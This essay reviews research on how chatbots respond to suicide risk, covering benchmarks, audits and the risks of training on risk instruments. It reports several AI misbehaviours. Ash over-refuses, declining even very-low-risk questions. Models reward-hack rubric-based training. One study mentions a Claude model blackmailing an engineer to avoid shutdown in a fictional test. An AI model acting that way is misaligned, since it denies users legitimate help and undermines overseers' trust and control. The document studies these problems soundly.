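*Independent clinical evaluation of general-purpose LLM responses to signals of suicide risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that the more signs of suicide risk a user gave, the less likely the model was to invite the user to keep talking. A clinician would normally do the opposite. The study tested only one model, which is now old, but the pattern is worth checking in every new model because a chatbot can give the correct helpline number and still end the conversation.

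### DistressBench's weighted criteria

VERA-MH applies the same rubric to every conversation, whereas *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 718 conversations its own list of criteria. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. A language model drafted most of the criteria from clinicians' notes, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafts, added many new criteria and weighted each criterion from 1 to 20.

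A reply's score is the share of the available points that it earns. For the student's message, a clinician might give 10 points for noticing a possible wish to be dead, 8 for asking about suicide, 6 for offering a crisis line and 2 for not lecturing. A warm reply that noticed the wish and didn't lecture, but did nothing else, would earn 12 of the 26 points, or 46%. Three LLM judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion. Their agreement with individual clinicians averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians.

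The researchers tested 25 models. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4% and the weakest 41.2%. Replies that clinicians wrote or edited scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria. The next table gives the share of weighted criteria that models met in each area.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model in that area |
|---|---|---|
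| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models do better when they only have to avoid saying something bad than when they have to act. Their low score for disclaimers may not matter much, though. The model that drafted the lists had instructions to include a disclaimer criterion for every conversation, and clinicians agreed only weakly on whether replies met these criteria (0.27, where 0 is chance).

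Scores hardly changed with urgency. Models scored 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. The Columbia screener's levels are useful only if the response changes with them. One model's safety filter seemed to react to the wrong thing, returning an empty reply in 34% of conversations where the user became agitated but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide.

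### What the gap between recognition and help contains

In DistressBench's best-known result, models missed at least one criterion about pointing to help in 35.3% of the conversations where they had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. The researchers examined 200 of these cases. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. Only 5.5% contained no route, which works out at about 2% of all recognised crises. Most of the rest were incomplete or too general for the situation.

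The scoring rule also widens the gap because the judges look only at the last reply. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in this sample, the model had suggested help earlier and didn't repeat it. A user who received a crisis number two messages ago may not need it again.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reports new research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The finding matches DistressBench so closely that it probably comes from the same study, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. If it is the same study, "fail to refer" is too strong, because the models in DistressBench nearly always suggested some kind of human help.

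A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and this probably affected the ranking. The leading model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and the model fell from first to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. Few people in crisis will want to read that much. VERA-MH's rubric marks a chatbot down for giving resources in an overwhelming way, so the same reply could score well on DistressBench and badly on VERA-MH. An independent repeat would be useful because Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, the company behind DistressBench, in 2025, although a panel of three entirely different judges produced almost the same ranking.

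The researchers also tried to find out why models miss criteria. They showed 22 of the models their own failed reply beside one that met the criterion. The models could usually pick out the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but they usually chose their own when asked only which message was better to send. Failures of this kind made up 85% of the criterion weight the models had lost. The models may have learned a poor standard, or some of the clinicians' criteria may be unnecessary. Rein and colleagues leave this open. They found only weak evidence that a high score matches clinicians' overall opinion of a reply, so a better score on the checklist does not always mean a better conversation.

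### When a user asks for a task

Some people in crisis ask for help with a piece of writing instead of describing their feelings. In a study published in August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make them more lifelike. Automated judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour.

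The newest models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it directly, and they connected people to human support more often than older models did. But they still wrote stories about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes. Kim's scale places a post at its top level if it contains a note or a goodbye, so a model that handles such a request as only a writing task can help with something the scale treats as an emergency.

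Adding a helpline number doesn't make a harmful reply safe. According to Axios' report on the research, *Study* (2026), help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, as when a model urges the user to seek support and then supplies the text they asked for. A rubric that gives points for urging support but has no criterion for supplying the text would pass that reply. Transluce also found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, chatbot apps are not generally safer than the versions developers use, so tests of the developer versions are probably a fair guide to what the public gets.

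Language models also have trouble with indirect language. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Between Help and Harm* that every model they tested handled ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

Tests that include only people in distress have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure how a chatbot treats a student who is merely tired. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Because OpenAI also makes one of the chatbots the test will be used to judge, results from other testers will be more convincing than the company's own.

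### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Simulations can't show how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors, including the first, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The Ash chatbot can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can show a banner with a crisis line. To look for failures, the researchers ran an LLM judge over every conversation four times. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

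| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs in which the judge had to flag a conversation | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, missed by the classifier and read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists found suicide or self-harm risk | 45 | 35 |
| Neither layer gave crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

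All three failures concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. The paper gives the failure rate as 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But that total includes 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, so the chatbot could not have failed in them. Excluding them raises the rate to about 0.56%, which is still low.

The true rate could be higher than the reported figure, which the researchers call a lower bound, because nobody read the conversations that the judge did not flag. The researchers also made the rule stricter for the second batch, which left fewer conversations to check and fewer chances to find a failure. They didn't count false alarms, so the audit can't show how many users saw an unnecessary crisis banner.

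The audit gives good evidence for having two layers. The classifier missed 80 conversations in which the psychologists found a risk, and the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to it. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier detected no risk. The chatbot used the earlier explanation to interpret the symbols, which a filter that reads messages without their context can't do, and offered help.

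### Why the test sets gave worse results

The same team tested Ash on published test sets, where it did much worse than in the audit. In the worst case for self-harm, 10% of its replies were harmful after the tester claimed the information was for a presentation. The audit's 0.38% measures something different, so the two figures don't conflict.

The researchers ran Ash's conversational model on the test sets without the classifier, and every prompt was about something dangerous. The audit covered the whole system and a random sample of chats, most of which had nothing to do with suicide. The test sets measured harmful or overly direct answers, while the audit measured missing crisis resources. A chatbot that gave a harmful answer and then added a helpline number would fail on the test sets but pass the audit. So the audit can't show that Ash rarely gives harmful answers to real users.

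One of the test sets also shows how a low failure rate can mislead. It has 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had rated by risk. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered directly.

| Clinicians' rating of the question | GPT-5 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 0.2% |

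GPT-5's answers follow the clinicians' risk ratings much more closely than Ash's do, although Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash adjusts its answers to the risk more appropriately than general chatbots. Ash was safer on the high-risk questions, a third of which GPT-5 answered directly. But Ash hardly ever gave a direct answer to even the safest questions, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. The low-risk questions also included one from someone asking how to help a suicidal friend. If a test counts every direct answer as a failure, a chatbot can get a perfect score by refusing to answer any question.

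### Agreement with clinicians is not an outcome

These studies all compare chatbots with the judgment of clinicians, or of models used in place of clinicians. None followed users to find out who attempted suicide or whether a reply had helped. Krishnan and colleagues warn that their results support no conclusion about what happened to the people who wrote the posts.

Agreement with clinicians is a reasonable goal for recognition, because a clinician is probably the best available judge of what a statement like "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" means. But a model that agreed perfectly with the clinicians in Woodford's review would also miss 69% of the patients who later harmed themselves, so agreement is a poor goal for prediction. A company can't use a high score on any of these tests as evidence that its chatbot can identify who is in danger.

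Agreement is also weak evidence about which replies help. In one of the three conversations that failed the Ash audit, the chatbot talked a user through an urge to self-harm but never mentioned a crisis line. The user later commented that the urge had gone away and that the chatbot had helped a great deal. One grateful comment proves little, since people who fared badly are less likely to leave one, but the audit had no better information about how any of its users felt afterwards.

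### Asking and inferring

A nurse asks the Columbia screener's questions directly, so a "no" to question 2 means that the patient denied having thoughts of suicide. A chatbot usually has to infer the answers from the conversation, and if such thoughts aren't mentioned, that may only mean that nobody asked. Software that scores silence as a "no" will put many people at the lowest risk level without any evidence.

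A great advantage of inference is that people may tell a chatbot things they would deny to a clinician. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst who died by suicide. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If her therapist had asked her the Columbia questions, she might well have answered "no" to all of them, and the form would have put her at the lowest risk.

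Chatbots should still ask questions as well as listen. Rottenberg's case is known because she wrote openly, and other users will only hint. But some may confide in a chatbot because it doesn't feel like an assessment, and a sudden list of six clinical questions could put them off. A single plain question at the right moment is probably a better compromise.

Developers could test whether a chatbot uncovers suicidal thoughts by simulating two users who write the same opening message. One has suicidal thoughts but admits to them only if the chatbot asks, and the other is just tired. Developers could then count how often the chatbot finds out which is which. VERA-MH's less open simulated users come closest to this, but clinicians often couldn't recognise them as less open.

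## How training on an instrument could fix its weaknesses in place

A test that compares a chatbot's ratings with an instrument's can't reveal where the instrument is wrong. If developers also train the chatbot on the instrument's ratings, it may learn the instrument's mistakes, and later tests, audits and training data may help preserve them. This worry is mostly inference. No published study seems to have trained a chatbot on a suicide or violence instrument and then measured how hard the instrument's errors were to remove, though researchers have shown some of the steps in other settings.

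### A perfect copy of an imperfect instrument

Suppose an instrument has rated 10,100 people, of whom 100 will attempt suicide within a year. It flags 50 of those 100 and 2,000 of the other 10,000. A developer trains a model on these ratings and then tests how well it reproduces them. A model that copies the instrument perfectly scores 100%, but it misses the same 50 people the instrument missed and has the same low PPV of about 2.4% (50 of the 2,050 people flagged).

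Now suppose a better model identifies 20 of the 50 people the instrument missed and clears 500 of the people the instrument flagged by mistake, without making any new errors.

| | Perfect copy | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags, out of 100 | 50 | 70 |
| False alarms, out of 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| PPV | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| Score on the developer's test | 100% | 94.9% |

A developer who saw only the last row would choose the copy. Training that penalises every disagreement with the ratings would also make the better model more like the copy. This follows from arithmetic and applies to any labels that contain errors.

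A model doesn't always copy its labels so faithfully. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable model trained on a less capable model's labels sometimes outperforms it. But according to *Trust Functions* (2026), theoretical work suggests that the stronger model inherits the weaker one's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets it correct them. If nurses ticked the wrong box at random, a model could average out the errors. But patients who deny suicidal thoughts because they fear a hospital stay all push the ratings in the same direction, so a model may learn that a denial means safety.

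A change of setting makes this worse. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when new data differed from the training data, simple training on weak labels often left the strong model less accurate than its supervisors. Going from hospital interviews to late-night chats is a large change of this kind. A language model already has some knowledge of suicide from the text it was first trained on, but that knowledge is biased too. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that mixing two biased sources generally doesn't recover the truth. Researchers have shown that models can inherit their teachers' errors, but they haven't shown that a chatbot trained on the Columbia scale inherits the scale's errors.

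### Points for covering the checklist

A model rewarded according to a rubric may learn to collect points instead of helping. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not. This step has the strongest evidence, although that evidence comes from general medicine.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical questions, using a rubric for each question and a strong LLM judge. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't have it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10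 and factual accuracy by 0.85.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something in an answer, and only 9% to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Using a cheaper judge also caused problems. By the end of training, all three leading models rejected 65% of the new points it awarded, up from 39% at the start. One common mistake was giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. For example, a judge making this mistake might give full marks for asking about suicidal thoughts and a plan when the reply asked only about the thoughts.

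*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's score on medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The paper attributes the decline to the way rubrics add up points. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

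DistressBench adds up points in much the same way, so a warm reply that never asked the student about suicide could still earn 12 of 26. The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give a reply points for a group only if it meets all of them. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than with ordinary rubric training but still well below the untrained model.

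Both papers used small models and LLM judges, and neither tested conversations about suicide, where the damage could be smaller or larger. Still, they found that a judge from the same family as the one that supplied the reward also detected the decline but made it look smaller, which should worry a company that grades its own chatbot.

### The same error for every user

Clinicians make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. Suppose every clinician in a hospital misses 30% of suicidal patients. If their errors were independent, two clinicians who saw the same suicidal patient would both miss the danger only 9% of the time. A chatbot with the same miss rate may repeat its error when someone tells it the same thing twice, so the chance that it misses the danger both times could stay close to 30%. Real clinicians share some errors, so the true difference is smaller. A clinician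 can also override an instrument, which a chatbot trained on it may have no way to do.

Extra checks help only if they differ from one another. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that all use definitions from the C-SSRS. Those definitions count any expression of suicidal ideation as unsafe, so all three agents could give the same label to a passing wish to be dead and a plan for suicide tonight. The agents may correct one another's errors in classifying a message, but they are unlikely to detect a flaw in a definition they share.

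The same could happen across companies. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) describes a public competition in which every entrant works from the same annotated posts and the same four-point risk scale. This makes the comparison fair, but if the annotators misjudged one kind of post, every entrant would have an incentive to misjudge it too. These arguments are inferences from how the systems work, since none of this research measured how far such errors spread.

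### Labels from models and outcomes nobody sees

Once a model can apply a scale cheaply, its developer has a good reason to let it label the next training set. Researchers already use models this way. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests replies to counsellors on a crisis chat line. To judge it, they needed to know which strategy each message used, such as reflecting a feeling or making a suggestion. They tested an ordinary language model against a psychologist's labels, and it did poorly on suggestions, with an F1 of 0.49. They then used the model's labels to train the classifiers that graded the tool. The tool was itself a retrained version of the same model.

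A misreading in suicide ratings could pass from one generation of models to the next. If a model reads "I'm fine, honestly" as a "no" to question 2, its successor might train on thousands of examples of that reading. If users disclosed less after an unwanted escalation, the new data would also contain fewer clear statements to learn from. Nobody has measured either effect for a suicide instrument.

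Knowing what happened to users could break this loop, but a chatbot company rarely finds out, unlike the researchers who corrected OxSATS. If the company flags a user who was never in danger and the user lives, it may credit its intervention. When a user it didn't flag dies, the conversation stops, as it does when someone loses interest. In the label example, the 50 missed people would be hidden among 8,050 unflagged users. Lawsuits and news reports reveal some of these deaths, but usually only when a relative finds the chats.

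### Laws and benchmarks that favour the old method

Neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law requires the Columbia scale, but an established scale is the easiest method to defend in court or to an auditor. A company that replaced it would have to explain why the new method had fewer studies behind it. An auditor who counted disagreements with the scale would also give the better model in the label example a lower score. No evidence yet shows that any company has kept a worse method for this reason, and the laws are probably too new to tell.

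Training on a benchmark could also teach a model an error that the original instrument doesn't contain. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests models on grading Reddit posts for suicide risk, using levels that it attributes to the C-SSRS. Its prompt defines ideation to include preoccupation with risk factors such as job loss or chronic disease. None of the five ideation levels in the C-SSRS includes worry about a job. A model that applied the original scale could therefore lose marks, and a developer who trained it for a higher score could move its grading further from the scale while appearing to follow it.

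### Labels and guidance in prompts

The closest experiment so far changed models' prompts rather than their training. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on about 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. The prompts included labels describing the post, clinicians' guidance on how to reply, both, or neither. Models given only the labels did not have to classify the posts themselves.

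An LLM judge checked each reply for 29 faults. Four concern inattention, such as missing signs of suicide risk. The table shows how many of the eight models became clearly more or less attentive than with a plain prompt.

| Source of the posts | Less attentive with labels alone | More attentive with labels alone | More attentive with guidance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forum on suicide | 4 | 0 | 8 |
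| Collection of self-harm posts | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Labels alone made replies less attentive in six of the 24 comparisons and more attentive in five. The type of label may partly explain these mixed results. The labels for the Reddit posts were themes from a classifier, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden, whereas the other posts were explicitly labeled as describing self-harm. The prompt also included an instruction not to mention the labels, which may have made some models less likely to name the risk.

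Labels can cause other faults. When Gemma-3-27B received labels for the posts from X, the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. Across the study, such faults included unreliable support services and unsuitable advice to escalate.

Guidance worked much better. On the Reddit posts, it cut the share of replies with any fault from 18–64%, depending on the model, to 2–5%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the guidance included an instruction to acknowledge the danger and the judge checked whether models had done so.

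Goel and colleagues compared a label that came with no instructions with guidance that told each model to silently choose one of three risk levels (crisis, elevated or standard) and then follow the instructions for that level. The result therefore supports linking each level to a response. It provides little evidence about grading itself, and it doesn't show that a chatbot can do without risk levels.

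Training a model on this guidance could entrench a different weakness. The crisis level covers anyone who expresses thoughts of wanting to die or mentions a past attempt, however long ago. The model must send them a short message that points to emergency services and a crisis line and asks whether they are safe. The student who wants to sleep "till it's over" might well get that message. The study can't show how often tired people would get it, because its posts were about suicide and self-harm.

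### Learning from criteria or from counsellors

*ClinMPO*, a method for training small models in psychiatry, shows in detail how clinical criteria can become a reward. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, used exam-style questions rather than a risk instrument, but a developer could apply the same steps to the Columbia scale:

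1. Five psychiatry experts wrote seven criteria for a good answer. Five cover clinical accuracy, one covers clarity and one covers organisation.
2. The researchers trained a reward model to apply these criteria, using 18,569 questions and answers that GPT-5 had generated from psychiatry articles.
3. The model in training writes several answers to each question. The reward model gives 0 or 2 points for each accuracy criterion, and either −1 or 1 for clarity and for organisation.
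4. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

An answer can earn up to 10 points for accuracy and only 2 for style, so the designers meant accuracy to matter most. On a deliberately difficult test, the largest model's score rose by about 4 percentage points to 32.4%, slightly above medical students' 30.9%.

But the reward model was much better at judging style than accuracy. On pairs of answers where both it and clinicians had a preference, it agreed with them every time on clarity and 97% of the time on organisation, but only 72% of the time on accuracy. Clinicians found fewer clinical errors in 49% of the trained model's answers and more in about 22%. When training turned a right answer into a wrong one, clinicians still tended to find the wrong answer clearer and better organised. If the same thing happened in a crisis chatbot,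 it could misread the student's message and give a clear, well-organised answer based on that misreading. Lin and colleagues leave crisis content to future work.

Astrin and colleagues trained CARE on counsellors' conversations instead of criteria. Sahar, a suicide-prevention chat line for Hebrew and Arabic speakers, asks its volunteers to rate each chat's effectiveness from 1 to 5. The researchers selected 1,000 chats in each language with a rating of 4 or 5 and used 800 of them for training. The model reads the conversation so far and learns to produce the counsellor's next message. It does not learn risk levels. When classifiers labelled the strategies, CARE's matched the counsellor's 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic, more often than those of untrained models.

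A model trained this way can learn counsellors' habits, though it can't learn the Columbia scale's cut-offs directly. Which habits it learns depends on the counsellors' own ratings, which don't record what happened to the person later. Someone who seemed calmer at the end may have felt better, or may have given up on the conversation. CARE only suggests replies to trained counsellors, who can reject a bad one, a safeguard that would be missing if a chatbot answered users directly.

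### Training with reasons

An instrument's ratings show which answer a model should give but not why. Research at Anthropic on a different problem suggests that including the reasons could make a large difference. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model behaved well cut misbehaviour from 22% to only 15%. When the replies in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

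In another set of training examples, quite unlike the test, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the model answered carefully. Training on this set worked as well as the best training on test-like cases, used about a twenty-eighth of the data, and led to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour.

Training on cases like those in the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes the test less useful for finding the problem. Similarly, a chatbot trained on forty variants of the student's message could pass a release test made of similar variants and still miss someone who hints at suicide in another way.

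Giving a model reasons could also entrench a mistake more deeply. If the training documents said that people at level 5 will probably attempt suicide, a model that learned this well would apply it in situations the developer had never tested. It would be better to explain that the levels describe what people report, that most people at any level will not attempt suicide soon, and that a low rating is no reason to dismiss someone. Kutasov's team also warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards, so good explanations can't make up for a bad rubric.

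### How easily a company could correct the problem

Developers can reply that software is easier to change than clinical practice. Hospitals widely used the SAD PERSONS checklist even though it missed most of the patients who later attempted suicide. A hospital has to retrain its nurses to correct such an error, whereas a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, and the correction reaches every user at once, just as the error did.

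Researchers are also finding ways to make rubrics harder to game. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training as the model's answers expose weaknesses in them. However, it preserves what the original rubric was meant to require, so it would probably also preserve a requirement that was wrong from the start.

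Being able to update a chatbot quickly helps only if the developer knows what to change, and a developer that never learns what happened to its users may not know. If the developer corrects the prompt but leaves the old labels in the classifier, the reward and the release test, the corrected chatbot may fail that test.

A more convincing reply is that developers can take only the definitions from an instrument. The label "expresses a wish to be dead" is right or wrong about a message, whatever the writer does later. If the labels in the first example had recorded only what people said, they would not be wrong for missing 50 future attempts, and copying them perfectly would be a reasonable goal. Krishnan and colleagues used clinical definitions this way to grade Reddit posts, but they also attached a response to each level. Developers would have to choose those responses on other evidence.

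### An experiment that would test entrenchment

Researchers could plant a known flaw in an instrument and measure how hard it is to remove. Clinicians would write several thousand conversations with imaginary users and record whether each user was really suicidal. In some, the user would deny suicidal thoughts but show other strong signs of danger. The flawed instrument would rate everyone who denied such thoughts as low risk.

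The researchers would then prepare four versions of the same model:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The flawed rule in its system prompt, with no training |
| Labels | Training on the flawed ratings |
| Reasons | Documents that explain and justify the flawed rule, then the same training on ratings |
| Dialogues | Training on clinicians' replies, with no ratings |

The "reasons" version would follow model spec midtraining, Anthropic's term for training a model on documents about a specification before training it on examples.

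Every version would talk to new users, some of whom would write in ways not found in the training conversations. Clinicians who had never seen the flawed rule would count how often each version treated a suicidal user as safe. The researchers would then give every version the same correction, first as a new rule in the prompt and then as increasing numbers of corrected examples, and count the errors again after each step.

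Entrenchment is the extra correction a trained version needs compared with the prompted one. Suppose the "prompt" and "labels" versions both miss 60% of suicidal users who deny being suicidal. If the new rule cuts this to 5% for the prompted version but only to 40% for the one trained on labels, training has made the flaw harder to remove. If both fall to 5%, the worry is largely mistaken for that model, and developers could train on an instrument now and correct it later. Testing each version on about 200 suicidal users who deny it would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%. The researchers should also repeat each training run several times, because results vary between runs.

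The same experiment could measure reward hacking if the researchers added a version trained on a rubric. They could use the design in *Rubric Dropout*, in which the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same replies to new cases every 20 training steps. If the first judge's scores exceed the second's by a growing margin, the model is probably learning to raise its reward without improving its replies. Clinicians would still need to read a sample of the replies, since both judges could make the same mistake.

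To test what happens when models write their own labels, the researchers could ask the "labels" version to rate new conversations, train another copy of the original model on those ratings, and repeat the procedure. They could then check whether the new copy makes the planted error more often and whether it needs more corrected examples to stop.

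## Trials and guidelines that put the response before the prediction

A developer who borrows only an instrument's definitions still has to decide how the chatbot should respond. Clinicians in England now face much the same task. In its 2022 guideline NG225, NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, told staff who work with people who have self-harmed not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who is discharged. NICE also told staff not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for either purpose.

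In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this approach to all mental health practitioners in England and called risk stratification "unacceptable". Its main evidence is that 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day, five of them in contact with mental health services. Staff had assessed four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

The 80% figure alone doesn't prove NHS England's conclusion that stratification doesn't work. Suppose a service has 100,000 patients and rates 95,000 of them low or no risk. If 100 patients die by suicide, 80 of them from that group, the rate is 0.08% in that group and 0.4% among the other 5,000, so the ratings would carry some information. The better argument for the ban is that a service that kept its best care for the 5,000 would withhold it from 80 of the 100 people who died.

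NICE's committee accepted that risk categories might help staff communicate, but judged that the harms outweighed this benefit, partly because a category implies that risk stays the same. Some researchers object that NICE's review of the evidence was too limited to justify such broad prohibitions. Neither document is evidence for or against the HCR-20, because NG225 is about self-harm and NHS England tells practitioners to manage the risk of harm to others by different principles.

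### Assessment, formulation and planning

NHS England asks for three things in place of a rating. One is an assessment in which the practitioner talks with the person about suicidal thoughts, past attempts, and what has made things safer or more dangerous. The practitioner may ask specific questions about intent and plans as part of a wider conversation, but should not take a denial at face value. NHS England prefers open questions, such as what is on the person's mind about suicide, to "Can you keep yourself safe?", which makes the person responsible for the answer.

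The formulation is a short explanation that the practitioner and the person agree on. In NHS England's example, a man called Jamil has attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out trying again. He is more likely to act when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and the idea of a new business help. The formulation gives Jamil no risk level, but a practitioner can use it to ask what he will do on an evening when he has been drinking and whether his brother could be part of the plan.

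Planning begins with anything urgent, such as calling emergency services or, in some cases, arranging a hospital admission. Otherwise the two of them write a safety plan, often in the six steps that the American psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown devised:

1. The person's own warning signs that a crisis is coming.
2. Things the person can do alone to cope.
3. People and places that offer distraction.
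4. People to ask for help.
5. Professionals and crisis lines.
6. Ways to make the person's surroundings safer.

Stanley and Brown also helped to design the Columbia scale, so safety planning did not come from a camp opposed to instruments.

Staff still have to decide who needs help first. NICE tells GPs to prioritise referring people whose distress is rising or who ask for more support. NHS England suggests that practitioners tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, for example that they are very concerned about someone's safety today. Even if that warning could be read as "high risk" in other words, it comes from a named colleague and applies only to that day, whereas a red box can stay in a patient's record for years.

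### The argument over "risk formulation"

NG225 requires a "risk formulation" in every psychosocial assessment, and some people who otherwise support the change have criticised this phrase. In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) welcomed NHS England's guidance but complained that the guidance keeps the phrase without defining it. They fear that clinicians will still believe they can assess and manage each person's risk of suicide, and that only the paperwork will change. They would drop the phrase and write about need, distress and shared understanding. One of them, Matthew Large, also led the meta-analysis of patient deaths in which almost half of the suicides were in lower-risk groups.

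The complaint applies more to NICE than to NHS England, which uses the phrase only when it quotes NG225 and otherwise writes "safety formulation". But changing the word doesn't remove the idea, because Jamil's formulation lists things that make an attempt more likely. A better defence is that the formulation describes conditions that raise the risk instead of predicting an attempt. "He is in more danger when he drinks" can improve a plan even if nobody can tell whether he will attempt suicide this month.

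Lundahl argues more broadly that risk assessment survives because it works as a ritual. Staff repeat a fixed procedure that reassures them, shows the public that psychiatry is doing something and gives auditors a form to inspect after a death. Lundahl considers England's risk formulations a ritual too, since they draw on much the same factors as the old tools.

This is a hypothesis, and many cases may have a more ordinary explanation, since a ward with three beds and ten patients needs some way to choose. But NHS England also blames pressure from managers and fear of legal trouble for the continued use of stratification. Its remedy uses the same pressures to promote its guidance. Regulators will monitor whether services adopt the guidance, and coroners can issue a formal report if they find that departing from it puts future patients in danger. If Lundahl is right, safety plans could also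 become a ritual, with staff filling in six headings because someone will check. The chatbot equivalent would be a helpline box that an operator displays mainly so that it can count the referral under SB 243.

### Why American hospitals still screen

By contrast, Lundahl writes that suicide risk assessments are still mandatory in the United States and that a clinician who skips one may face a lawsuit or criticism from regulators.

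Screening is also clinically useful because it can identify suicidal patients who would otherwise be treated only for the problem that brought them in. Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (2017) cites an estimate that up to 40% of people who die by suicide visit an emergency department in the year before, mostly for something other than self-harm. *ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* reports that about one in eight general emergency patients disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour when staff ask.

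*Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* gives results from a children's emergency department that screened 88% of its 19,653 patients. Of the 1,587 who screened positive for moderate or high risk, 181 (11%) later received treatment for a suicide attempt. Another 314 patients who had not screened positive were also treated for an attempt, almost two-thirds of all those treated. The screening found many young people worth talking to, but a negative result did not rule out a later attempt.

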